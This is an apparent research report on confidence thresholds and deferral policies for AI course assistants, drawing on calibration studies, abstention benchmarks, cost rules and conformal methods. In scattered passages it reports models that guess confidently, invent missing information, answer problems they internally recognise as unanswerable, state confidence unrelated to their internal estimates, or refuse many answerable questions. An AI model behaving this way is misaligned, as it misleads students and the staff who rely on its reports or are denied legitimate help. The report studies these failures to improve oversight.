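Newer models are now available, and the test questions were very different from a student's. For example, one asked for the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. But the larger models of each generation consistently did better than the smaller ones, so a course that chooses a small model, like EPFL's, may get one that is wrong more often and also worse at signaling when it is wrong.

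*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide between reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and other models. The correlation between stated confidence and actual accuracy averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. Overconfidence grew as questions got harder, and hard questions are the ones an assistant most needs to pass on. The non-reasoning models also gave confidence figures that were multiples of 5% in 91.4% of cases. If a model never gives a figure between 95% and 100%, a threshold of 97% has the same effect as one of 100%.

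A model's internal numbers may provide a better signal. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they contain a well-calibrated estimate of the model's accuracy, and that this estimate is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states. When the researchers read out the internal estimate and steered the stated confidence to match it, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), further training had a comparable effect. Most of the model's remaining errors came with low stated confidence, and its reasoning did not become less accurate. Both methods require access to the model itself, so they suit a university that runs its own model better than one that rents a commercial service.

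### Agreement among repeated answers

Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Any one of them might have looked convincing, but the differences between them show that the model was guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a score called semantic entropy. The software asks the model the same question several times, in their case ten. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, by checking whether each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, it measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. In the simplest version, if *p* is the share of answers in a group, the score is

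−Σ *p* ln *p*,

which means multiplying each share by its natural logarithm, adding up the results and dropping the minus sign.

Take the student who was ill. Suppose seven of ten answers allow a two-day extension with a medical certificate, two allow it with a penalty, and one refuses it. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is

0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.80.

The score ranges from zero, when all ten answers agree, to 2.30, when all ten differ, so 0.80 shows moderate disagreement. Seven votes out of ten don't mean there is a 70% chance that the extension exists. Staff would still have to check graded answers to learn how often the assistant is right at that score.

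Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for separating right from wrong answers. A version based on exact wording reached 0.691. Another method, which shows the model several of its own answers and uses the probability it gives to the main one being "true", reached 0.698. Semantic entropy still ranked the wrong answer above the right one in about a fifth of pairs. The tests used small models that are now old and gave them no passages to read, because models given passages made too few mistakes to study. An AI teaching assistant usually does have passages, so its figures could be quite different.

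The software can group answers incorrectly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly reported uncertainty. An assistant could make the same mistake with "Friday" and "Friday at 5 p.m." *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds that small changes to a model can shift the probabilities used to calculate the score, so the score shouldn't be treated as precise.

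A more serious weakness for courses is that repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. If the search finds last year's late policy, all ten answers will probably give 48 hours, and semantic entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects arbitrary errors but not consistent ones.

The method also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it always requires several answers, which here means generating ten times as much text and then comparing the answers. This may be practical for a forum with a few dozen questions a day, but perhaps not for a busy chat service. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes substitutes that need less computation. They estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal numbers without generating the extra answers, but again the developer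 needs access to those numbers.

### Similarity and sufficiency of the retrieved passages

An assistant that searches course documents already has a score from the search, the similarity between the question and the best passage. JeepyTA's 0.70 cutoff applied to a score of this type. The score requires no extra computation and is available before the assistant starts writing an answer.

Similarity mostly shows that a question and a passage share a topic. A passage about the penalty for late homework is very similar to a question about a late project but doesn't answer it. Brisson and colleagues found that similarity search alone didn't reliably find the passages their instructor considered necessary. For instance, short definitions could rank below longer passages that discussed the same ideas more fully. Their assistant instead looks up passages by concept and type, such as "definition"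 or "example."

It is more useful to check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define passages as sufficient if they support some plausible, definite answer. A language model can judge this without knowing the right answer or seeing the assistant's reply. On 115 deliberately difficult examples labeled by people, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged correctly 93% of the time after seeing one worked example and 87% without it. The check adds roughly one model call.

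Passages can be sufficient under this definition and still be wrong. If the search finds only last year's late-work policy, the passages are sufficient, and the student gets the old rule. If it finds both years' policies and nothing shows which one applies, the passages are insufficient because they contradict each other. The assistant might therefore defer to an instructor if the course materials include both the old and new syllabi, but it won't if they include only the old one. Clear dates on both syllabi would be better than a deferral because they could show which policy applies.

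Joren and colleagues found that models tended to abstain less often when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages but on only 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suggest that having any passages at all may make a model more confident.

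Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would be too strict, though. The leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, sometimes from general knowledge and sometimes by chance. In a course, whether a model can do without the passages probably depends on the question. It can explain recursion well without the lecture slides, but it has no access to an instructor's unwritten policy on illness. An assistant could reasonably require sufficient passages for questions about course rules and apply a looser standard to questions about the subject itself.

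Joren and colleagues also combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's own confidence in a simple statistical formula that predicts errors, and let the system abstain when the predicted risk of error was high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of one set of questions, its accuracy on those questions was over 5% higher than with the model's confidence alone. In another test, combining the signals did not help. The models date from 2024, but combining the signals still seems sensible because a model can misread sufficient passages or be confident without the information it needs.

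### A second model that checks the answer

A model can also grade the finished answer. It can check whether the documents support the answer, as Jill Watson's entailment test does, or judge the answer on its merits. Grading adds at least one model call and a short delay.

For EPFL's calculus course, Barghorn and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as an automated judge to rate the same 150 answers that five instructors rated. Averaged over correctness, relevance and completeness, the judge agreed with the instructors in 55.3% of cases.

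The judge often disagreed with the instructors, partly because relevance is a matter of taste. The instructors agreed with each other in 92% of cases on correctness, 86% on completeness and only 62% on relevance, an average of 80%. Many of the judge's disagreements were also small, such as "complete" versus "partially complete."

Large disagreements about correctness were rare. The judge marked 6.7% of the answers incorrect when the instructors considered them fully correct, and it made the reverse mistake in 4% of cases. Barghorn and colleagues conclude that automated evaluation is reasonably dependable for correctness.

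That conclusion looks too optimistic for deciding when to defer. The percentages are shares of all 150 answers, of which the instructors rated only about 19 incorrect. Four percent of 150 is six, so the judge gave full marks to about six of the 19 wrong answers, or nearly a third. It also rejected about ten of the 113 fully correct ones. These are small numbers, and a stronger judge would probably do better than o4-mini, which is now an old model. Still, a checker can agree with instructors on most answers and miss many of the errors, because errors are a small share of the answers.

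The judge was least reliable on suitability, and it differed most from the instructors when comparing the AI's answer with the course instructor's. The instructors preferred the human answer in 64% of cases, often because it gave a particular student a quick confirmation or a well-chosen hint where the AI gave a long explanation. The documents contain no guidance on how much help a student should get, so a checker has little basis for judging this unless the instructor writes some.

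Checking an answer with a different model from the one that wrote it reduces the risk of repeating the first model's misreading, but it doesn't help when both models rely on the same outdated syllabus.

### How often current models abstain

Some assistants have no separate confidence score and instead instruct the model to say when it doesn't have an answer. The success of this approach depends on how readily the model abstains.

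Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models discourages them from admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Models developed to do well on such tests will tend to guess, and retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn a point when the search fails. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. With a confidence target of 90%, for example, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A model that is exactly 90% sure would then gain nothing on average by answering, and a less certain one would lose points on average.

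In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 models would abstain from answering more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions had gone out of date since the model's training, some rested on a false premise, and others lacked essential information, such as math problems with everything deleted except the final question. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models show internal signs of recognizing an unsolvable problem but answer it anyway.

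This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately, because the two tests measure different behavior. A model may give a sensible percentage when asked for its confidence and still fail to abstain when it isn't asked. If so, a course would do better to request a score and apply its own rule than to let the model decide whether to answer. A carefully written instruction to abstain also helped in AbstentionBench, but didn't solve the problem.

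The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are long out of date, and the best current models do much better on at least one kind of test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a set of difficult factual questions that models must answer from memory. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The top score on the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from autumn 2026, is 54. The new questions are harder, so the change in questions doesn't explain the improvement.

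The leading models differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. That is roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the top net score, gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 59 right answers and five wrong ones, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Carbon answered about 63% of the questions with 93% precision, while Fable answered about 90% with 76% precision. Gemini 4 Argon was even more cautious, giving a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, but its lower net score implies that it answered fewer than half of all questions correctly.

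An instructor who wants few wrong answers might reasonably choose Carbon over Fable, even though Fable gets more questions right. But these tests measure memory, and a course assistant more often has to notice that a passage doesn't contain the answer. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) trained small models to do that. Even after this training, on a standard set of questions about short texts, they abstained on only about 72% and 73% of those the text couldn't answer.

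Models can also abstain too much, and a test that counts only correct refusals would favor the models that abstain most. In *Know2Guess* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B abstained on every question it should have declined, but also on 36% of the questions it should have answered. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did much better, abstaining on about 94% of the first group and under 4% of the second. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of its questions, and suggests that a model that abstains should at least tell users where to find reliable information.

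### Few tests use real course questions

Most of these figures come from trivia, general knowledge and multiple-choice questions. Students' questions are messier because they refer to "part b" or "what you said on Tuesday," and the right answer can depend on a decision the instructor hasn't made yet.

The few tests on real student questions cover only parts of the problem. Brisson and colleagues tested only whether the software understood what students were asking. EPFL's 150 questions show how an automated judge compares with instructors, but they cover only calculus and leave out course logistics. *Marcel* (2025), which describes a university support assistant, comes closer to the illness question. Its developers collected emails that students had sent to support offices, sorted them by whether the university's documents could answer them, and measured whether the assistant abstained on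 the ones the documents couldn't answer. The unanswerable emails covered subjects such as visa problems and late arrivals. These are administrative questions, but an instructor could test a course assistant the same way with last term's forum posts, including some that no course document answers.

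## Where to set the threshold between answering and deferring

Even if an assistant's confidence score equals the chance that its answer is right, the staff still have to decide how high the score must be before the assistant answers by itself. That depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a deferral.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is right, *w* the loss from a wrong answer, and *d* the loss from a deferral, which covers the student's wait and the instructor's time. We assume for now that the instructor is always right.

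If the software answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*w*. If it defers, the cost is *d*. Answering is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*w* < *d*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − *d*/*w*.

C. K. Chow published this rule, now called Chow's rule, in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong answer is relative to a deferral. It is 90% if a wrong answer is 10 times as bad as a deferral, and 97.5% if it is 40 times as bad.

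By the same rule, a threshold of 97% means that *d*/*w* is 0.03, so whoever chose it is treating a wrong answer as about 33 times as bad as a deferral. (About one in 33 answers deferred at exactly 97% confidence would have been wrong, so there are 32 needless waits for each error prevented.) Jill Watson's 97% measured something else, so the ratio is only a rough guide to its developers' priorities. A ratio of 33 seems too high for a question about where to find the slides, and it may be too low for one about whether a student who was ill will lose marks.

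The software doesn't need an exact value for *p*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether *p* is 88% or 96%. The costs are often harder to estimate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek note in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) that the two costs may come in different units. In a course, one is measured in lost marks and the other in hours of waiting. It may help to ask instructors how many students they would keep waiting to save one student from a particular wrong answer. An answer of five gives a threshold of 80%, and an answer of fifty gives 98%.

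The type of deferral also matters, because a referral burdens the student more than a question left on a busy forum.

Instructors make mistakes too. If an instructor gets a question wrong with probability *e*, deferring costs *d* + *ew*, and the rule becomes

*p* > 1 − *e* − *d*/*w*.

When *w* is 40 times *d*, an instructor error rate of 5% lowers the threshold from 97.5% to 92.5%. This assumes that an instructor's wrong answer does as much harm as the software's. The instructor's may do more if students are less inclined to check it.

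### One hundred questions

Suppose 100 questions arrive in a week. The software's confidence is 98% for 40 of them, 92% for 30, 70% for 20 and 40% for 10. Suppose also that the scores are accurate, the instructors are always right, and each deferral carries a penalty of 1.

| Threshold | Answered | Deferred | Expected wrong answers | Total cost if *w* = 10 | Total cost if *w* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
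| None (answer everything) | 100 | 0 | 15.2 | 152 | 608 |
| 50% | 90 | 10 | 9.2 | 102 | 378 |
| 90% | 70 | 30 | 3.2 | 62 | 158 |
| 97.5% | 40 | 60 | 0.8 | 68 | 92 |
| Defer everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The thresholds the rule gives, 90% when *w* is 10 and 97.5% when *w* is 40, have the lowest expected loss. The best threshold changes with *w* because of the 30 questions at 92%. Answering one of them has an expected loss of 0.8 when *w* is 10 and 3.2 when *w* is 40, while deferring it has a loss of 1 in both cases.

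When *w* is 10, the software cuts the total cost from 100 to 62. When *w* is 40, the lowest total cost it can achieve is 92, so it's hardly worth having. With the 90% threshold, the total cost would then be 158, and the course would be better off without the software.

Instructor error can reverse the decision about those 30 questions. If instructors get 6% of questions wrong and *w* is 40, the expected loss from deferring is 1 + (0.06 × 40) = 3.4, slightly more than the 3.2 from letting the software answer.

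### The risk–coverage curve

The same figures make a risk–coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and risk, the share of the software's answers that are wrong, on the vertical axis. Risk is 2% at 40% coverage, 4.6% at 70%, 10.2% at 90% and 15.2% at 100%. The curve starts nearly flat and gets steeper because the software first answers the questions it is most confident about.

The shape of the curve shows how good the score is. If the score were useless, the curve would be a flat line at 15.2%, since any selection of questions would contain the same share of errors. If the score were perfect, the risk would stay at zero until the software had answered every question it gets right, or 84.8% of the total, and then rise.

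A course can choose a point on this curve without deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than a deferral. It can limit the risk, for example by allowing at most 5% of posted answers to be wrong, and answer as many questions as the limit allows. Or it can fix the coverage by deferring only as many questions as staff have time for, such as 30 a week, and accept the resulting risk. Franc and colleagues prove that weighing errors against deferrals, limiting risk and fixing coverage all lead to the same kind of rule, in which the course ranks questions by their chance of error and draws a line between those the assistant answers and those it defers. In the example, a 5% limit and a staff capacity of 30 questions both put the line just below the questions at 92%.

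However, a limit on risk is easy to confuse with a threshold. With a 90% threshold, the software never answers a question that has more than a 10% chance of going wrong. A 10% limit on risk applies only to the average across answered questions, so it lets the software answer 89 of the 100 questions, including 19 that each have a 30% chance of going wrong. The safer answers bring the average down to 10%, but the students who asked those 19 questions still face the higher risk.

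### When instructors are busy

In practice, deferring a question has a greater downside when instructors already have a backlog, because the new question has to wait and may delay others. So far, this section has treated all deferrals as equally undesirable.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) works out the best policy for a language model that can pass questions to a queue of human experts. Its threshold follows Chow's rule, but with a *d* that includes the expert's time and all the extra waiting that one more question will cause. The threshold falls as the queue grows and is higher when the experts work faster.

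In the example with *w* at 40, *d* is 1 in a quiet week, and the software defers the 30 questions at 92%. If the backlog on the night before a deadline raises *d* to 4, the threshold drops to 90% and the software answers those 30 questions, increasing the expected number of errors from 0.8 to 3.2.

But a deadline also makes wrong answers more harmful, because students have no time to discover them. If wrong answers and delays both become four times as harmful, the threshold doesn't move. For the student who was ill, the harm from a wrong answer may well grow faster than the harm from a delay, because a student wrongly promised two more days won't submit on time, while one who hears nothing may submit whatever is finished to be safe.

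The model also requires the software to answer when the experts' queue is full, however low its confidence. A real course assistant could instead tell the student that it doesn't know and when the staff will be back.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, reach a similar conclusion about social media platforms, which often use fixed thresholds to decide which posts people should review. Fixed thresholds can overload reviewers when many borderline posts arrive, and in quiet periods they can leave mistakes that reviewers had time to catch. Their alternative sends a post for review only if the expected harm that review would prevent outweighs the delay it would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this method did much better than rules that ignored the queue.

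A course probably doesn't need anything so elaborate, because instructors know the deadlines months ahead. Using one threshold for ordinary weeks and another for exam periods might provide most of the benefit.

### When the scores are too high

Suppose the software in the example is overconfident. Its answers at 98% confidence are right 93% of the time, and those at 92% are right 80% of the time. Nobody knows this, so the thresholds stay the same.

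| | *w* = 10, threshold 90% | *w* = 40, threshold 97.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost that the scores predict | 62 | 92 |
| Actual cost | 118 | 172 |
| Cost of deferring everything | 100 | 100 |
| Lowest possible cost if staff knew the true accuracy | 88 | 100 |

In both cases the course would now be better off without the software. When *w* is 40, an error of five points in the top scores is enough to cause this. Underconfidence is less dangerous, since the loss from a needless deferral is never more than *d*.

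High thresholds are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that the answers above a threshold are right at least 97% of the time, staff would have to grade about 100 of them and find no mistakes.

A model's confidence often differs greatly from its accuracy. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open models on tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text. Average confidence was 74–97%, while average error ranged from 3% to 80%, and the models were most overconfident where they were most often wrong.

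Saketos and colleagues measured the effect of such errors. They had small Qwen models answer each question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as the confidence score. On medical exam questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the agreement score as the probability of a correct answer had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best method that learned the models' true accuracy from the experts. On two sets of math problems, where agreement was more informative, the same policy worked fairly well. A course that tested its assistant only on math questions could therefore badly misjudge how the assistant handles other subjects.

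Software that learns from experts gets corrections only on the questions it passes to them. If it treats a certain score as reliable too early, it stops deferring questions with that score and never receives the corrections that would reveal the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore propose a method that assumes the lowest plausible accuracy until enough corrections have come in. The problem is milder on a forum, where instructors can read the software's answers, but in a private chat someone has to grade a sample of them.

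### Learning to defer

A single error rate for instructors hides how much their accuracy varies by question. A human teaching assistant may be almost always right about extensions but much less reliable on an obscure Python error. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer," in which the software accounts for where the person is likely to go wrong.

They prove that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty to every deferral, is the special case in which the person does equally well on every question. In their medical example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. A fixed-penalty rule would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

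Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if only errors matter, the software should defer whenever it is no more likely than the expert to be right. A penalty for using the expert's time can be added. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) does this by combining a penalty for the expert's error with a fixed penalty for deferring.

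Suppose the software is 80% confident in its answers to two questions, and *w* is 10. One question is about a Python error, which the teaching assistants on duty would get right 75% of the time. The threshold is 75% minus 10 points, or 65%, so the software should answer. The other is about an extension, which an instructor would get right 99% of the time. The threshold is then 89%, so the software should defer.

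This difference is realistic, since models can outscore time-pressed educators on introductory programming questions but have no access to an unwritten illness policy. Courses that pass hard programming questions to a tired teaching assistant at midnight may be giving students worse answers than the model would.

Both papers also train the model together with the deferral rule, so that training can focus on the cases that people get wrong. A course that rents a commercial model usually can't train it this way. It can still estimate how accurate its instructors are on each kind of question, though forum archives seldom record whether an instructor's answer was right.

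A test can also overstate the benefits of a method if it doesn't penalize deferrals. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, which had no such penalty, software sorted small photographs into ten categories and could defer to a simulated person who was right about 95% of the time. Their method made the whole system 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for a method that estimated the model's and the person's confidence separately. But it deferred about 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the other method. That is about 23 extra deferrals for each error avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 23 times as bad as a deferral.

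Deferring to a fair-minded person doesn't guarantee fair results, either. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag used software to detect offensive tweets. On its own, the software wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. The simulated human reviewer's gap was 3 points. When the separate-confidence method decided which tweets to defer to that reviewer, the combined system's gap was 45 points. A course could check for a similar gap by comparing the final answers that, for example, native and non-native English speakers receive.

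### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention starts from an error rate that the staff are willing to accept. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply it to language models as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set of *n* questions with known answers.
2. Have the software answer each one, and record its score and whether it was right.
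3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that the software would have given. Questions it would have abstained on count as zero.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the target.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong.

Suppose the staff grade 100 questions like those in the example, and find one wrong answer among the 40 at 98% confidence, two among the 30 at 92%, and six in each of the other groups. The target is 5%. If the software answers the top two groups, the result is (3 + 1)/101, or about 4%, which meets the target. Adding the next group would raise it to (9 + 1)/101, or about 10%, so the software answers only the top two groups, which make up 70% of the questions.

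The guarantee holds even if the score is badly calibrated. A bad score just makes the software abstain more. This is an advantage over the cost rule, which fails without warning when the scores are inflated.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the software doesn't answer. If the software answers only 20% of questions, it can meet a 5% target even when a quarter of its posted answers are wrong.

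It is also an average over all the calibration sets the staff might have collected, and theirs may have been unusually easy. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that hold with a stated probability. To be 90% sure of meeting a 5% target, the staff could accept only one wrong answer among their 100 questions, instead of the four that the basic version allows. The software in the example would then answer only the top group, and its coverage would drop from 70% to 40%.

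Neither version can remove confident mistakes, such as an old policy, without also removing good answers that have the same score.

### How much the software must defer

Kotte gives a simple formula that staff can use before choosing a method. If the software gets a share *μ* of all questions wrong, and at most a share *α* of its posted answers may be wrong, it must abstain on at least

(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

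of the questions. This is what a perfect score would require, because it would remove nothing but wrong answers. In the example, *μ* is 15.2%, so a 5% limit requires abstaining on at least 10.7% of questions. The actual scores require about 29%, and the difference is the price of imperfect ranking.

Instructors rated 75.3% of the answers from EPFL's calculus assistant fully correct in the 150-question test. If EPFL wanted 95% of posted answers to be fully correct, the assistant would have to abstain on at least 21% of questions, even if it withheld only flawed answers. With nearly 700 questions in three weeks of exam preparation, that minimum would leave about 145 for the staff.

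Real confidence scores can be much further from perfect. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven open models could decide whether students' answers met particular grading criteria. On long chemistry answers, the larger models were right 74% of the time on average. By Kotte's formula, a perfect confidence score would let a model with that accuracy make about 82% of the decisions with a 10% error rate. With the models' stated confidence as the score, the share was only 4%. On two sets of short science answers, stated confidence gave shares of 31% and 17%.

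Setting a threshold is difficult partly because most scores are high. Across stated confidence and token probabilities, 86% of scores were above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have held back very few answers. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues sensibly advise basing thresholds on the scores a model actually gives, but this can't separate right answers from wrong ones where their scores don't differ.

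### Thresholds in automated grading

Among the uses of these methods in education, grading is the closest to answering course questions, since the software grades the answers it can score with high confidence and leaves the rest to a teacher. Grading is easier, though, because teachers have already graded many similar answers and there are only a few possible grades.

*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes two earlier systems. One used graded examples to set a threshold intended to keep errors within a limit. The other used the threshold that maximized Youden's index, which here is the share of correct grades the software keeps minus the share of incorrect grades it keeps.

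Using Youden's index to set the threshold implicitly treats a wrong result as worse than a needless deferral by the ratio of right results to wrong ones. For the 100 questions, that ratio is 84.8 to 15.2, or about 5.6. The index applies it whether the questions are about finding the slides or losing marks, so an instructor would do better to choose the ratio deliberately.

*Beyond the Score* (2025) uses a conformal method to score essays. The software gives a set of possible scores that contains the true one at least 90% of the time, instead of abstaining. A teacher can use a result like "three or four", but this approach would be harder to apply when a student asks about a deadline, because the student needs a single date.

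*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses graded answers to correct its confidence scores, sends low-confidence cases to a teacher and retrains on the teacher's corrections. On engineering answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the share the system graded itself from 90.3% to 44.6%. Its agreement with human graders on those answers rose from 0.672 to 0.840, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is a large gain, but teachers would have to grade more than half of the answers instead of about a tenth, so the choice of threshold still depends on how much time they have. The study took the teachers' corrections from existing grades and did not test the system in a live class.

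The system had to raise the model's confidence scores for a data mining course and lower them for the science and engineering answers. A threshold that works in one course may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same software.

### New assignments and new semesters

The conformal guarantee assumes that the new questions and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Roughly, the new questions must look like more draws from the same pool as the calibration questions.

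This assumption often fails in courses. Project 3 may use a library that the first two projects didn't. The staff may improve the syllabus, so students stop asking the easy questions it now answers. The vendor may update the model. Even renaming the software can change what students ask, as it seems to have done at Georgia Tech.

Errors can also occur in clusters. If an assignment contains a misprint, forty students may ask about it in one evening, and the software may give all forty a wrong answer.

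Last year's forum posts are an obvious calibration set, but staff need to grade the assistant's answers against this year's rules. If the late policy has changed from 48 hours to 24 and the assistant still has the old syllabus, its wrong answer will match the instructor's old post. Staff who grade against that post will mark the answer correct, and the error will count in favor of letting the assistant answer such questions.

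Kotte took the calibration examples from one dataset and the new examples from another. The error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each result didn't bring the error rate down to its target in any of the 14, although it helped a lot when the change was gradual. Switching datasets is probably a harsher change than moving from one semester to the next.

CHiL(L)Grader shows a milder change within a single subject. As it moved through batches of unfamiliar science questions, agreement on the grades it accepted fell from 0.764 to 0.410, then rose to 0.715. Raikote and colleagues retrained and recalibrated the system after every batch, but it still accepted 43% of the answers in the batch where agreement fell to 0.410. A teacher who trusted the threshold because of the first batch would have had no warning of the drop in the second.

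Cautious course staff could treat each new assignment as a new pool of questions. With a 5% target, the conformal formula would then require them to grade the software's answers to at least 19 questions about Project 3 before letting it answer any on its own.

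## How recommended answers are offered to students and instructors

A recommended answer is an AI-written answer that somebody still has to judge. In some courses, the student gets it immediately, with a warning, a source or a confidence percentage. In others, an instructor has to approve it first, or it may appear immediately and be reviewed by an instructor some hours later.

The differences matter most when an answer looks right but is wrong. For example, the assistant might rely on last year's syllabus and promise 48 extra hours to the student who was ill. Someone has to notice the mistake before the student relies on it.

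### A percentage beside the answer

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intelligent Assistant for Personalized and Adaptive Learning in Higher Education* (Sajja, Sermet and colleagues, 2023) describes VirtualTA, a University of Iowa chat assistant that students open inside their course's online platform. Each answer comes with a disclaimer giving a confidence percentage and the source. If no course document matches the question, the software tells the student that it tried to answer without one and recommends consulting an expert on anything important, but it does not notify an instructor. The developers also instruct the model to reply with something like "I'm not sure" when its confidence is low.

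The description of the interface doesn't define the percentage, so it's unclear what it measures. The description of how the software builds an answer does include a percentage, which is a search score. The software compares the question with passages of about 800 characters, picks the ten most similar, and drops any with a similarity of 75% or less. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

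That number mostly measures whether a passage shares the question's topic, so the outdated answer of 48 hours could easily carry a high percentage. Because of the cutoff, students would also never see less than 75% on an answer based on a course document. A student who sees 82% will probably take it as a four-in-five chance that the answer is right, which a search score doesn't measure.

The percentage might instead be the model's stated confidence, which has the calibration problems described earlier. Either way, students could interpret it only if the developers had graded a sample and published how often answers marked 80% or 90% were right.

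The source is more useful, because a student who opens it may notice that the syllabus is last year's. But a student who has just received a clear answer has little reason to open the document or check its date. VirtualTA also keeps an up-to-date record of course announcements, so it might find the new rule if the instructor announced it.

The 2024 version of Jill Watson warns students only about answers that fail its support check. This identifies at least some of the answers that need checking, which a disclaimer on every answer can't do.

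### Drafts that wait for approval

With AIDA, the University of Auckland's drafting assistant, the instructor judges the answers. *Oversight in Action* describes how it worked in a second-year course on object-oriented programming. The instructor controlled it by typing commands as comments on the forum, which AIDA hid from students:

1. A student posts a question, and the instructor decides whether to answer it alone or use AIDA.
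2. If the instructor wants background, the command "#help" produces two numbered lists, one of the five most relevant earlier posts and one of the five most relevant pieces of course material.
3. The command "#reply" requests a draft. The instructor can add the numbers of the items to use, and instructions such as how much detail to give.
4. AIDA, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, writes a draft that only the instructor can see.
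5. The instructor edits the draft, throws it away or publishes it.

In the first six weeks, the instructor used AIDA to answer 95 (38%) of the 253 posts that students wrote and didn't later delete. The instructor chose each of these posts without relying on a confidence score or failed check. The results therefore cover questions on which an experienced person expected a draft to help, and they may be a poor guide to the other 158. For instance, when a brief reply was enough, the instructor sometimes found it quicker to write one without AIDA.

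Over half of the 95 published drafts needed fewer than 10 edits, counting both additions and removals, and some needed none. For example, one student asked when a lecture recording would come out, and the instructor pointed AIDA to three earlier posts and published its draft unchanged. Most edits to the other drafts were cuts. In one answer clarifying a detail of an assignment, the instructor deleted an unnecessary code example.

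These figures probably overstate the quality of the drafts. They don't show how much text each edit changed, and they leave out the drafts that the instructor rejected. For general programming questions, the instructor often requested a draft without instructions, deleted it, and tried again with more guidance, so a published draft with two edits may have been the second or third attempt.

The researchers interviewed one instructor, who was satisfied overall. AIDA was especially helpful when the instructor knew an answer was in the assignment handouts but couldn't remember where. Choosing from the "#help" lists was less pleasant because they were long and some of the old posts had no proper answer.

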